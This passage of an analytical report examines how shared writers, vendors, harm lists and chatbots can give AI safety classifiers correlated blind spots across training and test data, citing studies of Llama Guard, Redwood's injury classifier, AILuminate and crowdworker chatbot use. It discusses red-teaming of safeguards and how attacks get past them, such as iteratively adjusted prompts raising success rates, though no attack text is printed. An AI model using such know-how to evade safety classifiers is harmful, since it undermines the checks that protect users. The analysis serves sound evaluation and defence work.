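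These results are good evidence that a guard can learn about harm in general from examples of particular harms. They also suggest that it will fail when the training data contains nothing similar to the missing harm. The data still covered cyberattacks after fraud was removed, and other kinds of misinformation after disinformation campaigns were removed, but copyright has no similar category. A request for the full lyrics of a song contains no threatening words, and people disagree about whether it is harmful at all. Two of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees were unsure how to judge a request for Ed Sheeran's lyrics. Emotional reliance may be more like copyright than like violence, because someone who says they prefer the chatbot to their friends isn't asking for anything dangerous.

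The experiment is small. Islam and Surdeanu give one score for each topic and version. The guard's score on violence rose to 100 after its violence examples were removed, which suggests that chance can move these scores by about a point. A larger model that learned more about copyright in its original training might also do better on the missing topic.

A more basic limitation is that the training and test prompts both come from WildGuardMix. Even without the violence examples, the training prompts share the test prompts' sources, labelling rules and perhaps typical wording. The guard could have recognised some violent prompts because they were worded like the unsafe prompts in its training data. In a real blind spot, both the subject and the phrasing may be unfamiliar. Islam and Surdeanu also removed topics that somebody had already listed, and a harm missing from every list may be less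 similar to anything in the training data. To separate the effect of topic from that of source, a researcher could repeat the experiment with violence prompts from an unrelated collection.

### Why developers want a common list

The strongest reason to use a list is that people without one leave out more. In 2022, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no definition of harm, and they produced no requests for malicious code. The MLCommons list includes hacking under non-violent crimes, so a buyer who orders data by that list is more likely to receive such requests. A list can also direct writers to rare but disastrous subjects, such as nerve gas, that they might otherwise neglect.

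Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same list. When two guards follow different policies, a difference in their scores may reflect the policies more than the guards, which is why Meta adopted the MLCommons taxonomy and hoped others would too. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) makes the same argument for a small guard based on AILuminate's 12 hazards. The guard's developers had to merge the hazards into seven categories, partly because there was too little public training data on child sexual abuse and weapons to support separate ones. Even a guard that starts from the common list may therefore give scores that aren't directly comparable with those based on the original hazards.

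Shared definitions also help people who write or enforce rules. Ghosh and colleagues want the taxonomy to give companies, academics and regulators a common language for minimum safety requirements. Many of its categories name crimes, which are easier to put into a contract or regulation than the word "harmful" alone. But the list refers to "unlawful" drug use without specifying whose law applies, the same problem that arose with the cannabis prompts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the standard in line with American cultural norms and held no public comment period.

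None of these benefits requires the training data and the test to share every category. As with two groups of writers, two lists with different omissions cover more requests than one list used twice. Real lists borrow from one another, however, which limits the gain. A developer could keep the common list for results that outsiders need to compare, and spend part of the test budget on prompts written without a list and sorted into categories afterward.

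## When paid writers use language models

A team writing training data and a team writing test data can have different members, writing guides and lists of harms, and still get their sentences from the same chatbot. Workers paid a fixed sum per prompt can finish more prompts if ChatGPT writes the drafts. They can also use it to rephrase a prompt, write a safe answer or choose a label. If people on both teams do this, the chatbot's patterns and omissions can enter both datasets.

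A client's options for dealing with this depend on what it knows. Some workers use chatbots secretly, against the rules. Some clients permit chatbots and can ask their writers which one they used and for what. Other developers openly generate prompts themselves, so they can choose one model for the training data and another for the test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reported that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so switching models gives only partial protection.

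### Summaries for a dollar

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of hidden language model use. In June 2023 the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for ChatGPT. They trained a classifier to tell 320 ChatGPT summaries from human ones written for an older study, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the new summaries.

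The range comes from applying two thresholds to the classifier's results. It rated 21 summaries as more likely synthetic than human, and 15 as at least 98% likely to be synthetic. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%. The researchers also recorded keystrokes and later used them to check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and at the stricter threshold the classifier labelled all five human. Another 13 contained pasted text but had little in common with the original abstract, and it labelled ten of those synthetic.

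The three researchers and three colleagues then tried to prevent such use on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for academic studies (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. Some read a direct request not to use language models, some an indirect request to use their own words, and some no request. The researchers also showed the abstract as an image, disabled copying and pasting, or did neither. The table gives the share of summaries that the classifier estimated were synthetic.

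| | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copying and pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use language models, combined with an obstacle to using them, cut use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model also helped little. Near-certain evidence, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's interface, identified 31 workers who had, but only 11 of them admitted it. Showing the text as an image would be a much weaker obstacle today, because chatbots can now read text in images.

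The summaries labelled synthetic scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for those labelled human, so a collection with fewer synthetic summaries should be more varied. The requests and obstacles did not change how similar the human summaries were, but workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. A client who judges each text by its quality may see little reason to stop workers from using chatbots.

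### Prolific and Mechanical Turk in 2025

Two years later, the rate varied widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged a participant for suspected language model use if the participant copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

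Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure is four people. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related internet addresses, and a few people may have been running many accounts. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* supports the Prolific figure with a larger sample. It found signs of AI help or other outsourcing in about 9% of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, although the researchers had tried to deter it.

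Both methods would miss somebody who retyped a chatbot's answer in full. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. The two results may be compatible, since people who do this only now and then could answer yes. Prolific also studied the problem and concluded that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data. But in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

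Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results in 2025. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but the drop from four flagged people to none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seems to have reduced AI use, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

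Some of the text that paid writers produce with language models reaches finished data sets. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers for written answers. Of these researchers, 38 had used such work to train models and 58 to evaluate them. Forty-four had noticed responses written by language models, and six of those researchers had kept at least some of the responses without marking them.

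### The people who train chatbots

No one seems to have measured how often the specialist contractors who now write much of the data for AI companies use language models. The evidence consists of interviews and leaked documents. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

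An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. They must not tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

Speed may be a poor clue to chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about six, although that difference could be chance. Style is easy to disguise. HuffPost Greece, retelling interviews from New Scientist, describes a trainer called "Alice" who tells ChatGPT to avoid the usual signs of AI writing and says that only the most careless people get caught. "Carol" began by using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and now uses one model to help write scenarios and another to help make the accompanying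 files. "Bob" used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did the same. He says managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban.

If reviewers mostly catch careless workers, the synthetic text they miss will be the text that looks most human. Its wording may be less uniform, but its ideas can still come from the same chatbot.

Scale AI had similar trouble earlier in its work for Google, according to documents that Inc. obtained. Landymore summarises Inc.'s report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Scale advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector of the kind that OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use. Scale says that Inc.'s story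 is full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before customers received anything. None of these accounts is specifically about safety data, though the same vendors sell it.

### Whether the texts become more alike

Xu and Malkin compared answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. They measured how close the answers were in meaning using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. Suspected chatbot answers had an average similarity of 0.535 to one another, compared with 0.347 among the other answers.

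A question included to check attention asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants named anyone in that category. Performers such as Taylor Swift made up 19% of the other participants' answers, but only one suspected chatbot user picked a performer. Two surveys full of chatbot answers would both underestimate how many people want to meet a performer.

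These comparisons have a serious weakness. The rates Xu and Malkin report imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. The two platforms attract different people, and if a few people on Mechanical Turk were running many accounts, their answers would resemble one another even if they hadn't used a chatbot. The 2023 comparison of summaries avoids this problem because all its workers were on Prolific, but they too chose whether to use a model.

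The classifier in the Mechanical Turk study provides better evidence that a chatbot has a recognisable style. In one trial, Veselovsky and colleagues trained it on summaries of 12 abstracts and tested it on summaries of four others. It was right 97% of the time, so ChatGPT's summaries had features in common whatever the subject. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite Padmakumar and He (2024), who found that help from a language model made different authors' writing more similar and its content less varied.

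### Refused and softened requests

A chatbot may also refuse to help write safety data. A worker who asks it for a prompt about making nerve gas may get nothing, or only a milder question about how nerve gas affects the body. If she submits the milder question and someone on the test project does the same, the training and test data both lack the more dangerous request, which creates a correlated blind spot.

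This is only a hypothesis, because the crowdwork studies involved summaries and surveys, and there are reasons to doubt it. A worker whose chatbot refuses may write the prompt herself, so the most harmful prompts would be the most likely to be human-written. She could also switch to a model that refuses less. And a blunt request for nerve gas is probably one of the easiest for a safeguard to recognise, so losing a few might do little damage. Losing requests that sound harmless would be worse, such as a question that only somebody familiar with a particular fraud would think to ask. A chatbot may never suggest such a question, and without a refusal the worker would have no sign that anything was missing.

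The damage also depends on how many workers use the chatbot. Suppose that one in 200 prompts written by people is of a certain kind and that the chatbot never writes that kind. Each data set has 1,000 prompts, assumed for simplicity to be independent. The table shows the chance that this kind is missing.

| Share of prompts from the chatbot | Missing from one given set | Missing from both sets |
|---|---|---|
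| 0% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 9% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 0.09% |
| 84% | 45% | 20% |

If writers use chatbots at the rate the 2025 studies measured on Prolific, those who write without one almost always supply the kind of prompt that the chatbot omits. At the Mechanical Turk rate, both sets lack that kind of prompt one time in five. If the two teams used different chatbots and only one chatbot had the gap, the chance that both sets lack it would fall to about 0.3% at the Mechanical Turk rate. Prompts by the same writer are not independent, so gaps would be more common than in the table.

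A vendor could test for softening cheaply. It could give the brief from a real project to several popular chatbots and to some human writers, then ask reviewers to rate how harmful each prompt is without telling them who or what wrote it. It should also count how often the chatbots refuse and find out what workers do after a refusal.

### A Bengali test written partly by Claude

Islam, Lia and colleagues openly used a language model to write much of the Bengali safety test in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (August 2026). One native speaker wrote 309 of the 879 prompts, drawing on court reports, newspapers and the files of human-rights groups. Four software agents running Claude Opus 4.7 produced the other 570 by writing a request about each of 114 harmful acts in five ways, two in English and three in Bengali. The styles ranged from a newspaper investigation to a casual message. Native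 speakers reviewed every line and revised or discarded prompts that didn't meet their standards.

The researchers tried the prompts on 18 language models. The responses were partly or wholly harmful for 56.9% of Claude's prompts and 47.6% of the native speaker's. This difference doesn't show whether Claude softens requests, because the two sets concern different acts and the reviewers could have restored anything that Claude had toned down. Models are also more likely to answer a softened request, so softening could have raised the figure for Claude's prompts. A proper test would compare unrevised requests that Claude and a person wrote about the same acts.

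The gap shows that the source of the prompts can matter. A developer with only Claude's prompts would have reported a failure rate nine points higher than one with only the native speaker's. Islam and colleagues could calculate the two rates separately because they had recorded where each prompt came from. A client whose workers secretly use chatbots has no such record and can't separate the rates.

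Human review improves model-written prompts, but reviewers may disagree about what sounds human. Two native Bengali speakers independently checked 143 prompts written by Claude. They agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 95.1% of the time, but on whether it was culturally authentic (something a native speaker might plausibly have written) only 51.7% of the time. The researchers attributed the disagreement about authenticity mainly to different views on mixing English words into Bengali.

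### Asking a model for variety

Developers who openly use a model to generate prompts can argue that it will produce more variety if they ask for it, since they can specify a different subject, style and kind of user for every prompt. By contrast, Veselovsky and colleagues noticed that Mechanical Turk workers often copied the task's instructions, and suspected that many had simply pasted them into ChatGPT.

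The Bengali test lends this some support. Its 17 harm categories include *hundi*, an informal way of sending money that criminals use for laundering, and *yaba*, pills that combine methamphetamine and caffeine. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety collections for 20 such terms and found a single match, the word "dowry". English collections would contain few Bengali terms anyway, but the search shows that a model can write about harms that other collections have neglected. People first had to supply the categories, using Bangladeshi law, charities' case files and news reports. They also decided to vary the style, and requests written like a newspaper investigation drew harmful or partly harmful responses 63.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% for casual messages.

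Xu and Malkin's survey also offers some evidence that models widen coverage, since suspected chatbot answers mentioned a median of four themes and the others only one. But the chatbot answers were more similar to one another, and a data set needs variety across the whole collection. Twenty people who mention one theme each could cover 20 themes, while 20 chatbot answers that list the same four cover only four. To find out whether a model widens coverage, a developer should therefore count the different kinds of request in equally large collections of human and synthetic prompts.

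Records of real attacks could give a model ideas it would not produce unprompted. Jiang and colleagues (2024), cited by Islam and colleagues, extracted 5,700 clusters of tactics from 105,000 attempts to get past safeguards. A developer could pick a tactic at random for each new prompt, much as *STAR* randomised its instructions to human red-teamers. The developer could also keep some of the clusters out of the training data so that only the test contains them.

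## What happens when safeguards meet prompts from other sources

If a safeguard's training and test data share writers, guidelines, a harm list or a language model, the safeguard should score well on that test and worse on prompts from other sources. Published results often show this pattern, but its cause is hard to identify. Prompt sets from other sources usually differ in labelling rules, proportion of harmful prompts and difficulty, and any of these differences can lower a score even if the safeguard has no blind spot.

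### Llama Guard on its own test and on other people's

The first version of Meta's Llama Guard, since replaced by newer versions, is an early example. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took the opening messages of conversations from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project and generated responses with an internal Llama model. Meta's in-house red team labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and responses using six harm categories. A random three-quarters became training data and the rest test data.

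The training and test data therefore had the same writers, labellers and harm list. If Meta's selection was representative, the 50 or so people who wrote 80% of Anthropic's attacks contributed about 220 prompts each on average, with about 170 in the training data and 55 in the test data. Some of Anthropic's workers had reused templates. Inan and colleagues say they removed badly formatted examples but don't mention removing near-copies.

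They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well Llama Guard and two older moderation tools ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful prompts in the test, which is 0.48 for Llama Guard's data. ToxicChat contains about 10,000 examples from real users' conversations with chatbots.

| Tool | Llama Guard's own test | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
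|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard scored a third lower on ToxicChat than on its own test. Familiarity with the test's writers can't explain the whole drop, because the other two tools also did worse on ToxicChat and neither had trained on Llama Guard's data. ToxicChat may be harder, and its ordinary conversations probably include fewer harmful prompts, which lowers any tool's score on this measure.

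Comparing Llama Guard with Perspective, a Google tool for moderating online comments, is fairer because both were tested on the same prompts. Llama Guard led by 0.217 on its own test but by 0.060 on OpenAI's and 0.094 on ToxicChat, so its lead shrank by more than half on prompts from other sources.

Either the shared writers or the shared harm list could explain this. Criminal planning makes up 58% of the harmful prompts in Llama Guard's data, while Perspective detects insults, threats and similar language and has no category for crime. Perspective was therefore likely to do badly on Llama Guard's test regardless of who wrote the prompts.

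Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard a description of each outside test's categories to reduce the effect of different rules. On OpenAI's test, this raised its score only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872. These small gains suggest that unfamiliar rules were only part of the problem, although a few examples may not be enough for a guard to learn exactly what another organisation prohibits.

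Llama Guard probably did more than recognise the crowdworkers' style. A system could label the hate-speech tweets by recognising who wrote them, but Meta's team marked 52% of the crowdworkers' opening messages as safe, so the workers' style revealed little about the label. Llama Guard's training also helped it on other data. After further training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as the underlying Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

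Meta could have checked whether the labelling rules or the unfamiliar prompts caused the drop by having its in-house team relabel some of ToxicChat and then testing Llama Guard on a relabelled sample that was about half harmful. A score near 0.945 would have suggested that the labelling rules were the cause, while a much lower score would have suggested the unfamiliar prompts.

### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

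Young (2025) later found even larger differences in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, dropping 6.5 points from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that benchmark scores may be misleading and that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

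The public and new sets are not directly comparable, because nearly all the new prompts are harmful. A guard should block 135 of the new prompts and allow the other ten. The makeup of the public set is less certain, because the rows of the paper's data table add up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total of 1,445. The counts in a later table fit 1,445 if Young left out the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection for testing attacks. The public set would then have 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

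A guard that allows almost everything will get most of those 500 harmless prompts right, but the ten harmless prompts in the new set can add very little to its score. It will therefore seem to generalise badly even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young doesn't report accuracy on harmful prompts separately for the two sets, so the last two columns below give estimates based on the published percentages. They assume that each guard was equally accurate on public and new harmless prompts.

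| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

The new set has only ten harmless prompts, so the assumption can throw off the figures in the last column by at most about seven points. On harmful prompts alone, Llama Guard 3's gap shrinks from 26 points to about three, because it missed most harmful prompts from both sources. The three most accurate guards still do 39 to 61 points worse on the new harmful prompts, so the sets' different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts don't explain their results.

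Chance doesn't explain them either. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, but the real margin is probably wider because the prompts fall into nine groups of similar prompts. With about 16 prompts per group and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the margin would be about 13 points. The wording of the guards' instructions also seems unimportant for the best of them, since Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the full set varied by only one point across seven versions of the wording.

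### Leaked prompts or unfamiliar ones

Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. Such training could explain why Qwen3Guard blocked about nine in ten of the public attacks, or it may have learned to recognise that style of attack from other examples. Public prompts weren't always easy to classify. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 57% on a public collection of attacks from 2022 and 2023 and 55% on another public collection.

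The new prompts also differ in kind, because Young wrote them to resemble legitimate requests. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to work. A guard might fail on these prompts because its training data had nothing similar, which would be a blind spot, or because anyone would find them hard to distinguish from honest questions.

Some of the failures may be disagreements about the rules. Two of the published examples concern a shop's returns policy, which neither Meta's harm list nor AILuminate's covers, so a guard that allowed them might have been following its own rules correctly. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but that shows only that they understood Young's rules the same way.

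Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts in the same style as the public collections would help to separate leakage from unfamiliarity. If it blocked about 90% of them, it must have learned the style, and it would have failed on Young's prompts because they are a different kind of request. If it blocked only 30%, it had probably memorised the public prompts.

The results contain no evidence of shared workers. If the guards' training data and the public tests have a common source, it is more likely to be the public collections, which any developer can download. The 145 new prompts also come from one research project, so they have their own patterns and omissions.

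Judging guards by the gap between their scores on public and new prompts can favour bad ones. A guard that blocked everything would score 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones, and so appear to generalise better than all ten guards. The two guards with the smallest gaps, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, each got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11% of its responses, the Granite model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A developer choosing a guard would learn more from the share of harmful prompts it blocks and the share of harmless ones it allows, reported separately for each source.

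### Redwood's contractors and one of its researchers

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to detect whether the last sentence of a short passage of fan fiction introduced an injury. Both paid contractors and Redwood's own staff looked for the classifier's weaknesses. Contractors wrote injuries that it missed, and Redwood added these to the training data (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*).

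The contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand. GPT-3 produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing such examples. Finally, the contractors made 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier and suggested replacements. Two-thirds of the adversarial training examples were GPT-3's variations on the contractors' ideas.

Redwood hired the contractors mainly through Upwork and the data vendor Surge AI. Contractors wrote the attacks for both the training data and the final test, and did most of the labelling for both. More than 100 people labelled data, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues don't say how many people wrote attacks for both training and testing, or how many of the test's writers came from Surge.

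Surge AI says it chose and trained a team for the project, and that when the team found a strategy that worked, it explored related ones. This is a sensible way to produce many successful attacks, but it could also concentrate them around a few ideas. Surge also helped Redwood check whether the filter made the stories worse, so one vendor was involved in both attacking the classifier and evaluating it.

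The adversarial training did not improve the classifier's results on ordinary passages, where it missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after. But contractors took longer to find failures after the training. Their average time per failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those it had trained on.

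Most of the failures contractors found involved indirect injuries, such as a sentence implying that somebody had died earlier. One of Redwood's researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a passage in which a character unmistakably dies. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the researchers searched, and they call this dependence on who does the attacking a serious limitation.

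They also tried the successful attacks on the final classifier against the earlier versions, and the attacks worked nearly as well. Most of the weaknesses had therefore probably been there from the start, and three rounds of attacks and retraining had not removed them. This is consistent with a correlated blind spot, which the contractors' shared training, tool and experience could have caused.

The researcher's success may have other explanations. The researcher may have known more about the classifier and was perhaps aiming for something severe, while contractors needed only an example that counted as an injury. A misunderstanding with the vendor had also removed the "unsure" option from the test labels, which meant that many borderline examples counted. The researcher's result is a single example, and nobody reported how long the researcher would have needed to find one with the original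 classifier, so the adversarial training may have helped against the researcher's approach too.

Redwood later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its original aim, a system in which no one could find an injurious output, and that its first announcement had sounded too positive.

### A secret test from the same suppliers

MLCommons designed AILuminate v1.0 to prevent leaks. Developers can use a practice set of 12,000 prompts, a tenth of which are public, while the 12,000 prompts in the official test stay confidential. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. MLCommons also has prompts in reserve that it can add to the official test to see whether models do worse on new prompts than on old ones.

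Keeping the official prompts secret stops a model from memorising them, but they can still resemble prompts it was trained on. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts for the pool. The practice and official sets cover the same 12 hazards and the same two imaginary users, one who asks directly and one who knows a few simple ways to mislead a chatbot. A developer who trained a model on the practice set, which the licence forbids, could teach it the suppliers' habits without seeing an official prompt. If all three suppliers had omitted the same kind of request, both sets would lack it. A model's practice and official scores would then match, and neither would reveal the gap.

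Some official prompts may also have close variants in the practice set. Suppliers could write several variants of one original prompt, and Ghosh and colleagues don't mention keeping those variants in the same set. If a prompt had five variants, each equally likely to go into either set, then for any variant in the official set, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of the other four was in the practice set.

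Most developers presumably train their safeguards on other data, so it matters more whether the same people produced that data. Outsiders can't tell, because Ghosh and colleagues don't name the suppliers. In their appendix, in a questionnaire about ways a benchmark can fail, MLCommons reports that its contracts forbid suppliers from licensing the same data to several buyers. This protects the prompts, but a supplier could still assign the same writers to a developer's training project.

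Using three suppliers should reduce omissions, unless all three find the same requests hard to think of. MLCommons reports in the questionnaire that it used groups of writers with different demographics, but that it did not record those demographics for the purpose of seeking more prompts from underrepresented groups. MLCommons supplied these answers itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which presents a similar framework for assessing benchmarks, explicitly assumes that benchmark organisations describe their work faithfully.

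### What MLCommons checked

Ghosh and colleagues published a plot of the suppliers' prompts that places those with similar meanings close together. Software divided the prompts into 13 clusters, and GPT-4 labelled the clusters, mostly by hazard. The plot doesn't measure how much the suppliers' prompts differ. Since every supplier had to cover the same hazards, their prompts would overlap on it even if their styles differed. The plot also can't show a kind of request that all three suppliers left out.

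MLCommons could learn more from the same supplier records by training a guard on two suppliers' prompts and testing it on the third's. If the guard did worse on the third supplier's prompts than on new prompts from the first two, and the third supplier's prompts were no harder, then supplier habits affected its performance.

Suppliers also had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of each prompt. This lets MLCommons compare failure rates on human and model-written prompts, a comparison also made for the Bengali safety test. But the record's accuracy depends on how well suppliers know what their writers did, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report what share of the prompts a model helped to write.

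To check that the prompts were realistic, 15 volunteers each reviewed 30 to 50 of them, or at most 750 in total, across four languages. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the prompts' lengths with those of real chatbot conversations and a mostly synthetic safety data set. But prompts of a realistic length can still leave out much of what people ask, and MLCommons states in the questionnaire that it did not compare the characteristics of its prompts with those from a chatbot in actual use.

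Red-teamers and annotators share the same written guidance. One rule allows a character in a story to encourage a crime but forbids the chatbot to do so in its own voice. Both groups need to know this to apply the policy consistently. But a red-teamer who knows the rule has little reason to request such a story, and an annotator who sees one will accept it. If the rule permits something dangerous, neither is likely to report it.

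The automatic judges that grade the responses also depend on the practice set. People from two companies labelled several models' responses to practice prompts, and MLCommons trained the judges on these labelled responses before using them to grade responses to the official prompts. Familiarity with the prompts helps here, because the judges only have to grade responses to this benchmark. They could still miss an unfamiliar kind of harmful response. MLCommons tried to limit this risk by making them more likely to call a safe response unsafe than to call an unsafe one safe.

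Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that all the prompts are single messages that suppliers produced to order, and that neither imaginary user is an expert attacker. An expert who adapted attacks to a particular model would get substantially more unsafe responses. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised its prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. An attacker who can keep adjusting a prompt should do better than one who can't, whatever the model's training data contained, so this increase isn't evidence of a correlated blind spot.

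AILuminate's design shows how a confidential test can share gaps with practice data, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether models that score well on it do worse on prompts from other sources. To find out, MLCommons could commission prompts from people who had never worked for its suppliers or read its guidance. It would then need to grade responses to both sets of prompts under the same rules and have human annotators check the automatic judges on the new set.

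## Separating the people who write training and test data

Commissioning test prompts from outsiders, as MLCommons could do, removes only some of the overlap a test may have with a safeguard's training data. A developer can change the people who write the prompts, the vendors that recruit them, the guides they follow, the harm lists that set their topics, and the software they use to write.

| Change between training and test | What it removes | What can remain |
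|---|---|---|
| Writers | Personal phrasing, favourite tricks and subjects | Habits that both groups learned from the same guide, trainers or chatbot |
| Vendor | The first vendor's trainers and reviewers | Workers who have signed up with both vendors, and the client's own guide and harm list |
| Writing guide | Imitation of the same sample prompts | Writers' own habits |
| Harm list | Gaps and narrow definitions in the first list | Gaps that both lists took from an older one |
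| Writing software | One chatbot's wording and refusals | Mistakes that most language models make |

Changing only the vendor may achieve almost nothing. Suppose a developer buys training prompts from one vendor and test prompts from another. Some of the second vendor's writers have already worked on the training project under an uninformative codename. The developer sends both vendors the same guide and harm list because it wants consistent work, and people at both draft their prompts with ChatGPT. The only change is that a different vendor's in-house staff train the writers and review their work.

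Two projects have gone further and brought in writers quite unlike the usual ones.

### Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

In Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge, 104 people used a web page to write prompts for image generators and report any harmful pictures that came back. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) reused the page's design and recruited 524 contributors through universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Contributors saw 12 images per prompt from several unnamed models, submitted the harmful ones and labelled the type of harm. There may have been more than 524 contributors, because a processing error left 58% of Karnataka's records without a writer's identity.

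| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 2,396 | about 20,500 |
| Languages | 21 | 25–55 in each region |
| Prompts that switch language mid-sentence | 42.2% | 20% |
| Prompts with a culturally specific term | 74% | 58% |

Only 83 prompts appear in both PLACES and Adversarial Nibbler, but two groups will rarely type exactly the same sentence, so comparing the prompts' meanings is more informative. On a map of those meanings, the two collections overlap on violence and sexually explicit scenes, while a large part of Adversarial Nibbler lies well away from anything in PLACES. Most of that part came from one person, so a single prolific writer can make two groups look more different than they are.

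Contrary to what one might expect, Adversarial Nibbler also had a larger share of prompts with cultural terms. Those terms were often about art, while the new writers' references were spread more widely over food, ritual, law and social life. Recruiting locally seems to have increased the range of subjects more than the frequency of cultural references.

The best evidence about blind spots comes from an "Other" box on the submission form. The form listed the same harm types as the earlier challenge, but contributors could choose "Other" and explain why if none fitted. About 15% of submissions included such a comment, although almost none from Nigeria did. Some contributors objected to pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple, or of peacocks kept as pets, which Indian law forbids. A contributor in Ghana reported a picture of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo. Another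 asked for a surgeon from the Ewe ethnic group and got a picture of a White man operating on a sheep.

Some of these pictures may not need a safeguard, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond to such requests. But a developer can only decide this after somebody has reported the problem. Adding a comment box also takes far less work than writing a new harm list.

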